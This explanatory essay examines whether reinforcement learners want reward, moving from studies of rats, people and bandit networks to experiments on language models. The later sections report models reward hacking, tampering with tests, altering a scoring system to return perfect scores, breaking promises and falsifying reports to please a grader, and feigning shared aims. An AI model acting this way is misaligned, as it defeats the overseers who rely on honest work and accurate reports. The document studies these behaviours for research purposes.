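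He adds that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things all earn the same score, so training favours them equally and we can't tell from the score which one the robot is doing.

The comparison with evolution is limited. Our distant ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't desire it, and natural selection couldn't favour such a desire. People, however, acquire a concept of feeling good when they are young. Reinforcement can also adjust a person's behaviour many times a day, while natural selection works over generations. Evolution is therefore good evidence that selecting for something needn't produce a desire for it, but poor evidence about how often reinforcement produces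 a desire for reward.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, points out that natural selection can't plan or model the world, but it produced people who do both, for instance when they play the board game Go and want to win. So a training method's lack of goals doesn't show that the learner it trains has none. Gwern and Turner can both be right, because evolution produced creatures that plan, and most of them don't plan for fitness.

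Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the training process with the learner. Training can search for behaviour that earns high reward without producing a learner that searches for reward. Turner recalls a dispute with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had claimed in a talk that reinforcement learning trains systems to maximise reward. A commenter on *Reward is not the optimization target* suspected that Bengio meant the training process while Turner meant the learner, though Turner was fairly sure that Bengio meant the learner too. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, defends a modest version of its conclusion. He thinks some learners may well pursue reward, but that the claim needs an argument because it isn't true by definition.

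### How the signal could gain value

Turner's argument leaves open how much credit a thought about reward would get when a learner does have one. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes examines this further by dividing the learner into two parts. One part predicts and plans, and chooses whatever it currently finds most attractive. The other has no understanding of the world and only adjusts what the first part finds attractive when reward is larger or smaller than expected. Together, the parts tend to increase reward, but the planning part aims at whatever the adjustments have made attractive.

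To want reward, a person first needs a concept of it, even if she would love it when she came across it. Byrnes thinks that people's concept is roughly "feeling good". Credit assignment then has to attach value to the concept, and as a first approximation he thinks the credit goes to whatever she is thinking about when the reward arrives. The credit can go to the wrong thing. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett says she once felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, but discovered later that evening that she was coming down with flu.

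If credit goes mainly to whatever comes just before a surprising reward, the reward signal comes too late to get much of it, and the sight of the candy is more likely to get it. But the brain doesn't always seem to assign credit so strictly by timing. If somebody punches you in the back while you are thinking about last night's television, you don't usually end up dreading the programme. Byrnes suggests that your attention turns to the pain before your brain assigns the blame. If the same thing happens with pleasure, the thought "this feels wonderful" would arrive in time to get some credit. Timing may therefore do more to prevent a desire for a signal that nobody can feel than to prevent a desire for the feeling.

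Because of blocking, the first good predictor of a reward also tends to keep the credit for it. Suppose a child already expects a reward of exactly 1 from candy. If she then thinks about the reward signal in her brain while eating candy, the prediction error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the signal gains no value.

This works only if candy predicts the reward exactly, and real rewards vary. Imagine instead that candy brings 1.5 when she is hungry and 0.5 when she isn't, and that she notices how good she feels only on hungry days. With a learning rate of 0.5, the values change as follows:

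| Day | Reward | Does she notice the feeling? | Error | Value of candy afterwards | Value of the feeling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | – | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| 1, hungry | 1.5 | Yes | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 2, not hungry | 0.5 | No | −0.75 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 3, hungry | 1.5 | Yes | 0.38 | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| 4, not hungry | 0.5 | No | −0.56 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| After many days | 1.5 or 0.5 | On hungry days | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

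The candy had all the value at first, but the feeling ends up with more because it is on her mind only when the reward is large, while the candy is there every time. The example is artificial, since a real child could also learn that candy is better when she is hungry, and would then credit much of the reward to her hunger. But it suggests that blocking slows learning to want good feelings without preventing it. A drug or an electrode can get around blocking more directly, by delivering a reward that nothing had predicted.

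Brains also have built-in biases about which things to associate. Rats easily learn to link a sound with a shock or a taste with sickness, but not a sound with sickness or a taste with a shock. Byrnes suspects that some of the brain's predictors receive only fairly simple sensory information, so they could credit a reward to the smell of candy but not to an idea from a neuroscience textbook. He says he is still confused about how this works. Such a bias would make it harder to want something as abstract as a dopamine signal, but it would do little to stop people wanting pleasure, which they can recognise without knowing any neuroscience.

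Hearing about a reward makes a learner want it only slightly. Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings and has read papers about how it acts on dopamine, but the thought of taking it hardly appeals to him. People become addicted to cocaine by taking it, not by reading about it. A planner can therefore know that an option would bring a lot of reward without wanting it, because it judges the option by how attractive it seems now, and the knowledge alone doesn't change that. People do try drugs on a friend's recommendation, but they may do so out of curiosity or to fit in, and the craving usually comes later.

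A desire for reward could also start as a means to an end. When Byrnes first got a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter, but after a while he was taking it out with no idea why. In the same way, someone who takes a pill to feel confident at parties might come to want its effect even on evenings at home.

Byrnes concludes that a weak wireheading drive is hard to avoid and a strong one is easy to avoid. By his definition, a drive is strong only if the learner cares about nothing besides reward, so it stops being strong as soon as anything else gains some value of its own. The second conclusion follows from this definition, but it isn't very reassuring, because a woman who cared a thousand times more about the feeling of heroin than about her children would still have only a weak drive.

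### The two-armed bandit

Turner was mainly thinking of model-free learners, and Gwern argues that he is wrong even about some of those. The example is a two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers, one of which pays better. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose the left lever if it pays better. If the experimenter then swaps the levers, the network keeps choosing left until a lot more training changes its choice. It has learned an action, and doesn't pursue reward in any interesting sense.

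Gwern then imagines training a network with a memory, feeding it its past rewards and swapping the levers from time to time. After training, the experimenter freezes the network's connections, so reinforcement can no longer change it. When the levers swap again, the network still adapts to get more reward. It tries the old lever perhaps five times, gets nothing and switches to the other.

Probability theory explains why it would wait. If the good lever pays 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, a failure on the left lever is four times as likely when the levers have swapped as when they haven't. Let the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 500. After n failures in a row, ignoring the chance of another swap in the meantime, they are:

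odds of a swap = 4ⁿ ÷ 500

After four failures, the odds favoring the other lever are about 0.5, so the left lever is still the better choice. A fifth failure raises the odds to about 2, which makes it better to switch. Training can produce a network that behaves as if it made this calculation, because networks that switch too early or too late earn less reward.

Experiments support the basic idea. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a small network on 20,000 two-lever problems, each with new odds and 100 choices. At every step the network received its last choice, the reward that followed and the trial number. The researchers then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new problems. The best versions lost less reward through bad choices than two standard algorithms, though more than the mathematically optimal method. Without the reward input,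 the network did no better than chance.

*RL²* (2016) reports that another network trained on its own rewards came close to the best human-designed methods. In *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn*, two example networks chose the better lever 99.8 and 97.2 per cent of the time on problems where the odds kept changing. A cue that signalled each reversal further reduced mistakes.

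These networks clearly use their past rewards, but it is less clear that they want reward. Gwern points out that one could replace the trained network with a one-line rule that repeats the last choice if recent rewards add up to enough and otherwise switches. It would be odd to say that this rule wants anything. Turner's pizza test, which offers the reward without the thing that usually causes it, doesn't help here, because the bandit's levers produce nothing except reward.

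A better test would train a network to collect apples, with a reading of its past rewards as an input, and then break the link between the apples and the reading. The result would probably depend on the training. A network could have done perfectly well by going after apples if every apple had brought reward, but it would have had to learn to follow the reading if many apples had been rotten and only the reading revealed where the good ones were.

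Mice faced a similar problem in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*. They licked to the left or right for water, and the better side changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Over many sessions they learned to follow whichever side had recently paid more often. *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc* models how a brain could do this without changing its connections after every trial. In the model, the network that chooses actions receives the dopamine error as information about which choice is currently good. A mouse could use its dopamine signal this way while wanting only the water.

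### Do people pursue reward badly?

The cognitive neuroscientist Seth Herd thinks that people do pursue reward, but aren't very good at it. He thinks they imagine a few striking outcomes of each option and roughly average how rewarding those seem, rather than adding up all the reward the option would bring. A woman considering Nozick's experience machine might vividly imagine her family's suffering, and that one image could outweigh decades of bliss.

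On this view, people should come closer to pursuing reward itself as they get better at reasoning. Herd's example is a sophisticated hedonist with plenty of time and money who says, "I love new experiences", and no longer seems to care much what they are, as long as they are exciting.

Herd isn't sure how to test the theory in people. One approach would be to see how they respond to correction. A shopper who has added up her bill wrongly will accept the right total when someone shows it to her. If the woman offered the machine fully accepts that she would feel much better in it and that her family would be fine, but still refuses, she doesn't seem to be making a mistake about reward.

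Herd could reply that she has accepted this only intellectually, and that it hasn't changed how rewarding the machine seems when she imagines it. But this reply is very close to what Byrnes says about cocaine, so Herd and Byrnes would largely agree about what happens in her brain. They would disagree about whether to call it pursuing reward badly or caring about her family.

They would still make different predictions about people who reason unusually well. If Herd is right, such people should be more willing to enter the machine. Brilliant people who give up comfort and pleasure for a cause or for somebody they love are easy to find, but a few examples can't show what happens on average.

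### What the convergence theorems assume

Some mathematical results seem to guarantee that a learner will come to pursue reward. They prove that, under certain conditions, a learning algorithm converges on the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner thinks if these conditions held in real life, a learning algorithm could force you to become a drug addict.

In one of these algorithms, value iteration, the value of a reward spreads backwards to every situation from which the learner could reach it. Suppose cocaine gives a reward of 100 and is ten steps away, while staying at home gives a reward of 1 at every step. With γ at 0.9, staying at home forever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. From home, the cocaine is worth 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35. Once this value has spread back to home, the learner sets off to get the cocaine. Loving its home gives it no further reason to stay, because the 10 already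 includes everything it loves about home.

Value iteration assumes that the algorithm is given all the rewards in advance. A learner that doesn't know where the rewards are has to find them by trying things, and the standard proofs for such learners assume that it keeps trying every action in every situation, which no person or animal does. Turner notes that an AI that tried every action even once would quickly destroy itself. Many animals have evolved a fear of heights, so they don't need to learn about cliffs by falling off them. And if a person never takes cocaine, its reward can't change the value of anything they do.

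Byrnes thinks people don't wirehead partly because their learning is incomplete. If a person's values came to match her rewards perfectly, even in situations where she could control the reward signal directly, she would choose to control it. Even this wouldn't require her to have a concept of reward, because a table listing the best action for every situation would get just as much reward without wanting anything.

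### If desire is itself a matter of reward

So far, "desire" has meant whatever attracts a learner to one option over another. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder argues instead that to desire something is for your brain's reward system to treat it as a reward. Roughly, this means that perceiving or coming to believe that the thing has happened tends to produce a reward signal. Desires usually also lead us to act, and satisfying them usually feels good, but Schroeder regards these as typical effects of desire rather than what desire is.

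A football fan watching at home, for example, can't help her team win. On Schroeder's theory, she still desires a win, because of how news of a win would affect her reward system.

The signal is part of what makes the win something she desires, but it doesn't follow that she desires the signal itself. For that, she would need a brain that treated a rise in its own reward signal as a further reward, so that finding out the signal had risen would tend to produce more of it. This is possible in principle, but the theory gives no reason to expect it in an ordinary fan, who may never have heard of a reward signal.

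The theory has the odd implication that a rat stimulating its own brain learns to press the lever as if it had got something it desired, although it hasn't. That is because the electrode produces the reinforcing effect without the rat first perceiving anything that its reward system treats as a reward. This fits Shizgal's view that the rat can't tell what valuable thing the lever delivers. But most of us would say that a rat that crosses an electrified floor to reach the lever wants to get there, and Byrnes's broader use of "desire" allows this.

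### When would each account predict a desire for reward?

On most of these accounts, a learner can come to want reward under some conditions. The evidence from animals and people has different implications for each account.

| Account | When a learner should come to want reward | A finding that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Turner | It was already acting for the sake of reward, or it met the signal before it could foresee the effects. | Olds's rats couldn't foresee what the current would do to them, and some pressed until they were exhausted. |
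| Byrnes | It has a concept of the reward or the feeling, and has experienced an unexpected reward at first hand. | Synofzik's patient asked for a higher voltage after he had felt what it did. |
| Gwern | It can observe its own rewards, and what earns them keeps changing. | Mice learn to follow the side that has recently paid, although they may want only the water. |
| *Physics of RL* | Its tasks are varied, and thinking about reward helps with many of them. | People lead varied lives and like to feel good, but most refuse Nozick's machine. |
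| Herd | It is good at predicting how rewarding each option will be. | More people accept the machine when their friends have already gone in, which could mean either better-looking rewards or fewer people to leave behind. |
| Convergence theorems | It has tried everything many times. | Most people who try an addictive drug don't become addicted, so a little exploration often isn't enough. |
| Schroeder | Its brain treats a rise in the signal as a reward in its own right. | The patients with electrodes asked for happiness or relief, and none of the reports describes a request for the signal as such. |

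The accounts disagree most about a person who understands the signal, has felt its effects, can easily get more and also loves other things. Turner would expect her love of those other things to give her a reason to stay away from the signal. Herd would expect her to go back for more as she got better at predicting its effects. The woman with the pain implant is the closest real case, and she did some of both.

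## Do language models trained by reinforcement pursue reward?

Some of them do, if pursuing reward means acting on beliefs about what a grader will score highly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 model. It broke a promise 87 per cent of the time after learning that its grader rewarded finished work, but 9 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. There is much less evidence that any model wants the reward number itself.

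A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of writing. Developers then have it attempt tasks, such as fixing a program, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a set of automatic tests or another model with a list of criteria. After each round, the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

Good behaviour alone can't show what such a model is following. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers' intentions will give the same answers as one that follows the grader. This is the same problem as with the robot whose goal was the only red object around, and it has arisen in practice. A simple game-playing program got reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin.

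### Tricks, verdicts and numbers

Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the grader tests the program on only three lists. The model could write a program that gives the right output for those three lists and fails on all others. Exploiting a flawed grader like this is called *reward hacking*, and a model can do it without thinking about the grader. For example, a system trained to play a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race, though it had no concept of a grader or of reward.

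A *reward-seeking* model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If it believes that the grader will test its sorting program on thousands of lists, it writes one that works, so it may never cheat. Højmark and colleagues point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their work, that neither reward-seeking nor cheating implies the other. But they expect models that cheat in sophisticated and varied ways to be reward-seeking too.

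A model could also care about the reward number, which the training program uses to adjust the model. Such a model would want a high number even if the grader disapproved of its answer, for example if a bug gave full marks to bad work. In ordinary training, the program computes the number after the model finishes its answer, and the model never sees it. The model could still know about the number from reading about how developers train models like it.

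### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research (which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour), separated the grader from the people it is supposed to serve by changing what a model believed about each. "Belief" here means information that guides what the model writes, whether or not the model has conscious experience.

They started with a choice that hardly matters. A programmer using the language Python can build a list in a single line, called a list comprehension, or step by step with a loop. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks that didn't mention anyone's preferences, and compared how often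 each copy wrote comprehensions:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when the grader prefers loops

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that follows its users, and zero for one that writes comprehensions out of habit, because it would use them equally often in both copies.

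There were about 4,600 documents for each side of the conflict, written as news articles, company memos, academic papers and so on. They described what graders and users like but never how AI models respond. Otherwise the model might have imitated the AI models in the documents, which would not have shown whose approval it was pursuing.

Each copy had to learn about two conflicting preferences because a simpler version of the experiment failed. In that version, the researchers took a model they had already trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it only that an invented European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions for the leadership's sake. A model that cares about its users could similarly infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. It can't make this inference if it has learned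 from the documents that users want the opposite.

The full experiment set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented European law. The law served as a control because a model has little reason to follow it. The experiment also included two other style choices, one between single and double quotation marks and the other between two ways of handling errors.

### A broken promise

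The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints of o3, which are copies saved at different points in its training. All four came from training meant to make the model more capable, before any safety training.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users, the leadership or the law. The gaps in conflicts among the other three changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to anyone with a preference.

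The increase was clearest on short Python problems and uncertain on a set of longer programming exercises. On tasks that combined coding with a moral dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank. The researchers don't know why the results differ so much between tasks.

Disagreements about quotation marks are harmless, so a further experiment tested honesty. The model needs a tool to finish its task, but a supervisor will grant access only if the model promises never to use it, so the model can't finish without breaking its promise. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

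| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise about doubled when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, while the late checkpoint's odds rose by a factor of nearly 70.

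Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often as it did after reading the ones that favoured finishing the task, so those documents didn't cause its dishonesty. Most of the gap comes from the other copy, which became honest after reading that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents also said that the leadership wanted the task done. Both copies did what the grader rewarded, which is hard to explain by a general tendency to lie or to finish tasks.

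In one run that the researchers chose as a clear example, the model recalled in its written reasoning that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests and that unfinished work would fail them. It made the promise and broke it. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could avoid a penalty by falsifying reports to a regulator.

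The o3 that OpenAI released had safety training, so these figures don't measure how often it would break a promise. They also come from short tasks and a single training run, and much more capable models now exist.

### Does the method measure what it is meant to?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. One version learned to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified all three. For example, when the choice was between comprehensions and loops, the grader-pleasing version favored the grader over users by 81 points.

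On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the version rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the extra training hadn't fully overcome this. That is plausible, since the training did move the gap towards users on all four sets of tasks. But it means that the change in the gap from one version of a model to another is more trustworthy than the size of the gap in any one version.

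The late o3 checkpoint might also have a larger gap just because it better remembers what it read. When asked directly, all four checkpoints could state the grader's preference, and they usually recalled the other side's too. But the later checkpoints mentioned the documents more often while working on a task. On ten of the task sets, the late checkpoint mentioned them in about 11 per cent of its longest pieces of reasoning, compared with 1 per cent for the early checkpoint.

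The researchers therefore recalculated the gap using only runs in which the model had correctly recalled somebody's preference, and the gap still grew. This check is fairly weak, because on each of those ten sets it kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's runs. On the four main sets of tasks, nearly all the mentions in the o3 models' reasoning were about the grader rather than users or the leadership. Some of the gap's growth may therefore come from which preferences the model thinks of while it works. That seems to be part of reward-seeking rather than an alternative to it, just as a student who thinks about the examiner and never about the reader is writing for the examiner.

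A more serious challenge comes from the researchers' own test of a method that takes less compute, which states the conflict in the prompt instead of training on documents. The early and late o3 checkpoints both favoured the grader again, but the gap didn't grow consistently with training, and it shrank on several comparisons.

They suspect that the late checkpoint more often recognised the stated conflict as a test and tried to work out what the tester wanted. It had also become worse at following instructions in general. GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, was even more erratic. In one version of the test, it favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons, but adding one line to the prompt changed these margins to −9 and −5.

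One reason to trust the documents over the prompts is that the documents gave the result the researchers expected, that reward-seeking rises with training. That reasoning is somewhat circular, and the prompt method had passed its own check with models told to please a particular party. A better reason is that a conflict spelled out in a prompt is easier to recognize as a test than a belief learned in training. The researchers searched about 80,000 responses from the document-trained models and confirmed only one in which the model suspected that the information about graders might be there to mislead it. However, a model could have doubts without writing them down.

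Training on the documents might also have changed the models in ways unrelated to beliefs. The researchers didn't compare the models on a broad range of unrelated questions before and after training. They also usually trained each copy only once, but when they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the results stayed within 6 points of each other, which is too little variation to produce a gap of 78 points.

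### Does cheating lead to reward-seeking?

Reward hacking is common even in recent models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's cheating rates on impossible coding problems as 37.5 per cent and 20 per cent in two different conditions, the lowest among the models compared.

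To find out whether cheating goes together with reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues used two models from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Redwood had rewarded the models for passing automatic tests without checking how they did it, and both had learned to tamper with the tests. The researchers then measured how strongly these models followed the grader's taste in comprehensions and loops:

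| Model | Average grader gap before learning to cheat | Average grader gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned the tricks that the models had learned, so learning only those tricks would not explain why the models gave more weight to the grader's preferences about lists. At least in gpt-oss-120b, learning to cheat seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader's preferences in general.

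Redwood's staff had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b adopted cheating more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about reward more openly, which matches the measurements. But the documents were about OpenAI's grader, and Kimi K2.5 comes from a Chinese company, so it may have had less reason to treat that grader as its own. Its smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it cares less about being graded.

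Reward-seeking can also grow without much successful cheating. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines part of the same o3 training and reports that the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low throughout. If a grader's standards are good, attending to them helps a model do honest work, so rewarding that work could also reinforce attention to the grader. Fixing every flawed test might then reduce cheating without preventing models from becoming reward-seeking.

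Learning to cheat can lead to worse behavior than reward-seeking. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a model about reward hacking and then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, and also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about malicious goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. Schoen and Nitishinskaya gave the o3 checkpoints some of the same tests and found nothing similar. A model can apparently focus heavily on its grader without becoming malicious, although o3's broken promises show that this focus can still cause harm.

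### Thinking about the grader

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search that reasoning for thoughts about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the story a task presents. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means choosing a character's move using something the player knows but the character doesn't.

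Metagaming became more common during o3's capability training, even on tasks where the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed. Its reasoning included speculation about whether a hidden evaluation would penalise it for changing its answers in one task, and about whether the scoring depended on certain keywords in another. The model also looked for a grader in its environment more often.

The effects of safety training varied widely across tasks. On a task that tempts the model to falsify records, the share of runs with metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent at the end of capability training to 2.7 per cent in the released o3, and the share with misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. On a test where a high score would supposedly stop the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misbehaviour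 rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

The first of these results is encouraging, but it could mean either that o3 learned to be honest for its own sake or that it stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which. Metagaming seems to be rare in everyday use. They confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled conversations inside OpenAI with Codex, the company's coding tool, and in about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT turns from public use.

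A model can think about a grader and then ignore it, just as a student can know how an examiner marks essays and still write the essay she wants. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026), a study of models rewarded for misbehaving, includes a test in which a user asks for something and claims to be one of the model's graders. A second model reads the first one's private reasoning and records separately whether it mentions the grader, whether it treats the grader as a reason to answer, and whether it suspects a test. Only treating the grader as a reason to answer is direct evidence of reward-seeking.

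Researchers can also examine the activity inside a model's network for thoughts about graders that it never writes down. AI companies publish some of this work in system cards, their reports on testing new models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. These signs appeared even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

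Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5's internal activity distinguished between tasks that were easier and harder to exploit for reward, and that this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is better evidence that the model pursues reward than awareness of the grader alone, because it shows that the representation affected what the model did. But the reward could have fallen either because the model stopped exploiting graders or because it lost track of what the task required.

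Hidden awareness may be more common where cheating is easier. Digital Applied (2026), in a commentary on the same card, reports it in about 24 per cent of training episodes on coding tasks with a high risk of grader hacking. In 6 per cent, the model actively exploited the grader. We can't compare these figures with the 5 per cent for Opus 4.8, because that figure isn't limited to high-risk coding tasks.

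Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model talks about being evaluated much more than earlier models did, but that the company has so far found only modest effects on the model's behaviour. Awareness of graders is therefore well documented in newer models, but this finding is weaker than the one about o3, where changing the model's belief changed whether it kept its word.

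### Does any model want the number?

A model has direct control over its reward if its grade of its own work sets that reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions. In the first, an outside measure of quality set the reward. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was its reward.

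The models did simple arithmetic, judged whether film reviews were positive and summarised news articles in a sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds. When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the quality of the summaries stayed low, at about 0.05. With outside grading, reward and quality were both about 0.20.

Self-grading alone accounts for some of the inflation. On summaries, models whose grades had no effect still graded themselves about 0.55 too high, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. The outside measure counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can get a low score. Some of the 0.55 may come from this fault in the measure rather than from overconfidence. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, models that set their own reward inflated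 their grades by only about 0.20.

Africa and Ting also prove that always giving yourself the top grade is the best policy in a situation like this. Suppose honest work earns at most 0.7 per round, a top grade earns 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Top grades forever are worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. One round of honest work followed by top grades forever is worth at most 0.7 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.7. The honest first round lowers the total by at least 0.3, whatever γ is.

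But the proof shows which behaviour would earn the most reward, and doesn't show what a model wants. Whenever one of these models wrote a high grade, it got a high reward, so training made high grades more likely. A model with no concept of reward would have learned the same thing, as Turner's argument about what reward strengthens would predict. Mistral also continued to get about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so it was still doing the task.

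One further test would be to tell the trained model that from now on only low grades will earn reward. A model that pursued reward should start giving itself low grades without further training, while one that had only learned to write high grades would keep writing them. Both models tested are tiny by current standards, so a larger one might respond differently.

In a few cases, models have interfered with a score directly. According to *Reward Hacking*, Claude Mythos Preview twice altered a scoring system during tests of dangerous capabilities so that it always returned a perfect score. Developers don't normally train a model on its scores in such tests, so a perfect score would probably have reinforced nothing. The model may have been trying to get a good result on what it took to be its task, rather than a high reward number.

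Some of o3's reasoning sounds more like a desire for the number. In one run, the model wrote about how to "maximize final reward" and said it cared only about its grade for the conversation. But it used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, so we can't tell from its words which of them it was pursuing, if it distinguished between them at all.

The contrastive experiments also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval as a way to avoid being changed by training or to gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues count all of these motives as reward-seeking, because each would make the model follow what it believes the grader rewards.

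The method could be adapted to test whether a model cares about the grader's verdict or the reward number itself. One copy of the model would learn that the grader approves of honest answers, but that a bug in the training program gives the highest reward to dishonest ones. The other copy would learn the reverse. The first copy would be more honest if the model cared about the verdict, and the second would be if it cared about the number. None of the experiments on o3, gpt-oss-120b or Kimi K2.5 made this comparison, so the evidence that these models follow the grader doesn't yet show that they want the number.

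## What does the evidence from brains show about AI trained by reinforcement?

People draw opposite conclusions about AI from the evidence on brains. Some argue that humans learn by reinforcement, yet most avoid heroin and would turn down Nozick's experience machine, so an AI trained by reinforcement should also care more about things in the world than about its reward. Others argue that rats skip meals to press a lever that stimulates their brains, and some people give up their families for a drug, so an AI that can reach its own reward signal will also give up other things for it.

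People's restraint about heroin and brain stimulation is reassuring about AI only if it comes from reinforcement learning itself. If it comes from social instincts, the price of heroin or the difficulty of reaching one's own brain, an AI might lack it. The restraint would also have to last when the reward is easy to get and has already been tried, and most people who refuse have neither had easy access nor tried it.

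The argument that AI trained by reinforcement will pursue its own reward signal, as rats seem to when they press a lever to stimulate their brains, works only if the rats want the signal itself. They may want only the lever. The argument also assumes that a learner that understood where its rewards came from would behave like a rat, which doesn't understand this. And it doesn't account for the mice that stopped stimulating themselves when it hurt, or for the fact that most people who try cocaine don't become addicted.

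Flies, rats and humans probably inherited much of their reward machinery from common ancestors, so similarities between them are weaker evidence about AI than similarities between three unrelated kinds of learner would be.

### How a language model differs from a brain

A child gets rewards such as food and hugs for years before she hears about dopamine. A language model learns in the opposite order. Before its reinforcement begins, it is trained on text about rewards, graders and AI systems that cheat.

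When Turner compared early thoughts about reward to thoughts about blue walls, he overlooked that learning from text would make thoughts about reward possible from the start. He acknowledged this in a note he added to his essay in 2025. He now says that training on human approval "may well reinforce such thoughts", and that the question has to be settled by evidence.

Training a language model on text before reinforcement makes reward-seeking more likely. A child spends years learning to value candy before she learns about her reward signal. Blocking, in which an established predictor of reward keeps a new one from gaining credit, then helps protect the value of candy. In a language model, the thought of doing the job well has no such head start over the thought of pleasing the grader. But the model has also read about honest workers and people who refuse drugs, which gives it other motives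 too.

A model trained by reinforcement usually can't perceive its reward. People don't perceive their reward signals directly either, but they feel pleasure and can come to want it. Nobody knows whether a language model has anything like pleasure.

In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes describes how a visible sign of reward could change what a future AI wants, if the AI learns as a brain does. If a programmer rewards the AI by pressing a button that it can watch on video, the AI comes to want the button pressed after a few rewards, because the press comes just before each one. If the programmer instead hides the button, pauses the AI whenever it sends an email, scores the email, and delivers the reward as the AI starts up again, the reward seems to the AI to come from sending the email. Byrnes thinks sending a good email would then simply feel satisfying, like swallowing food when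 hungry.

Ordinary training of language models is more like the hidden button, so a model is less likely to desire the reward number. But a model can often see or guess what a grader checks, and the o3 experiments suggest that this is enough to make it pursue the grader's approval.

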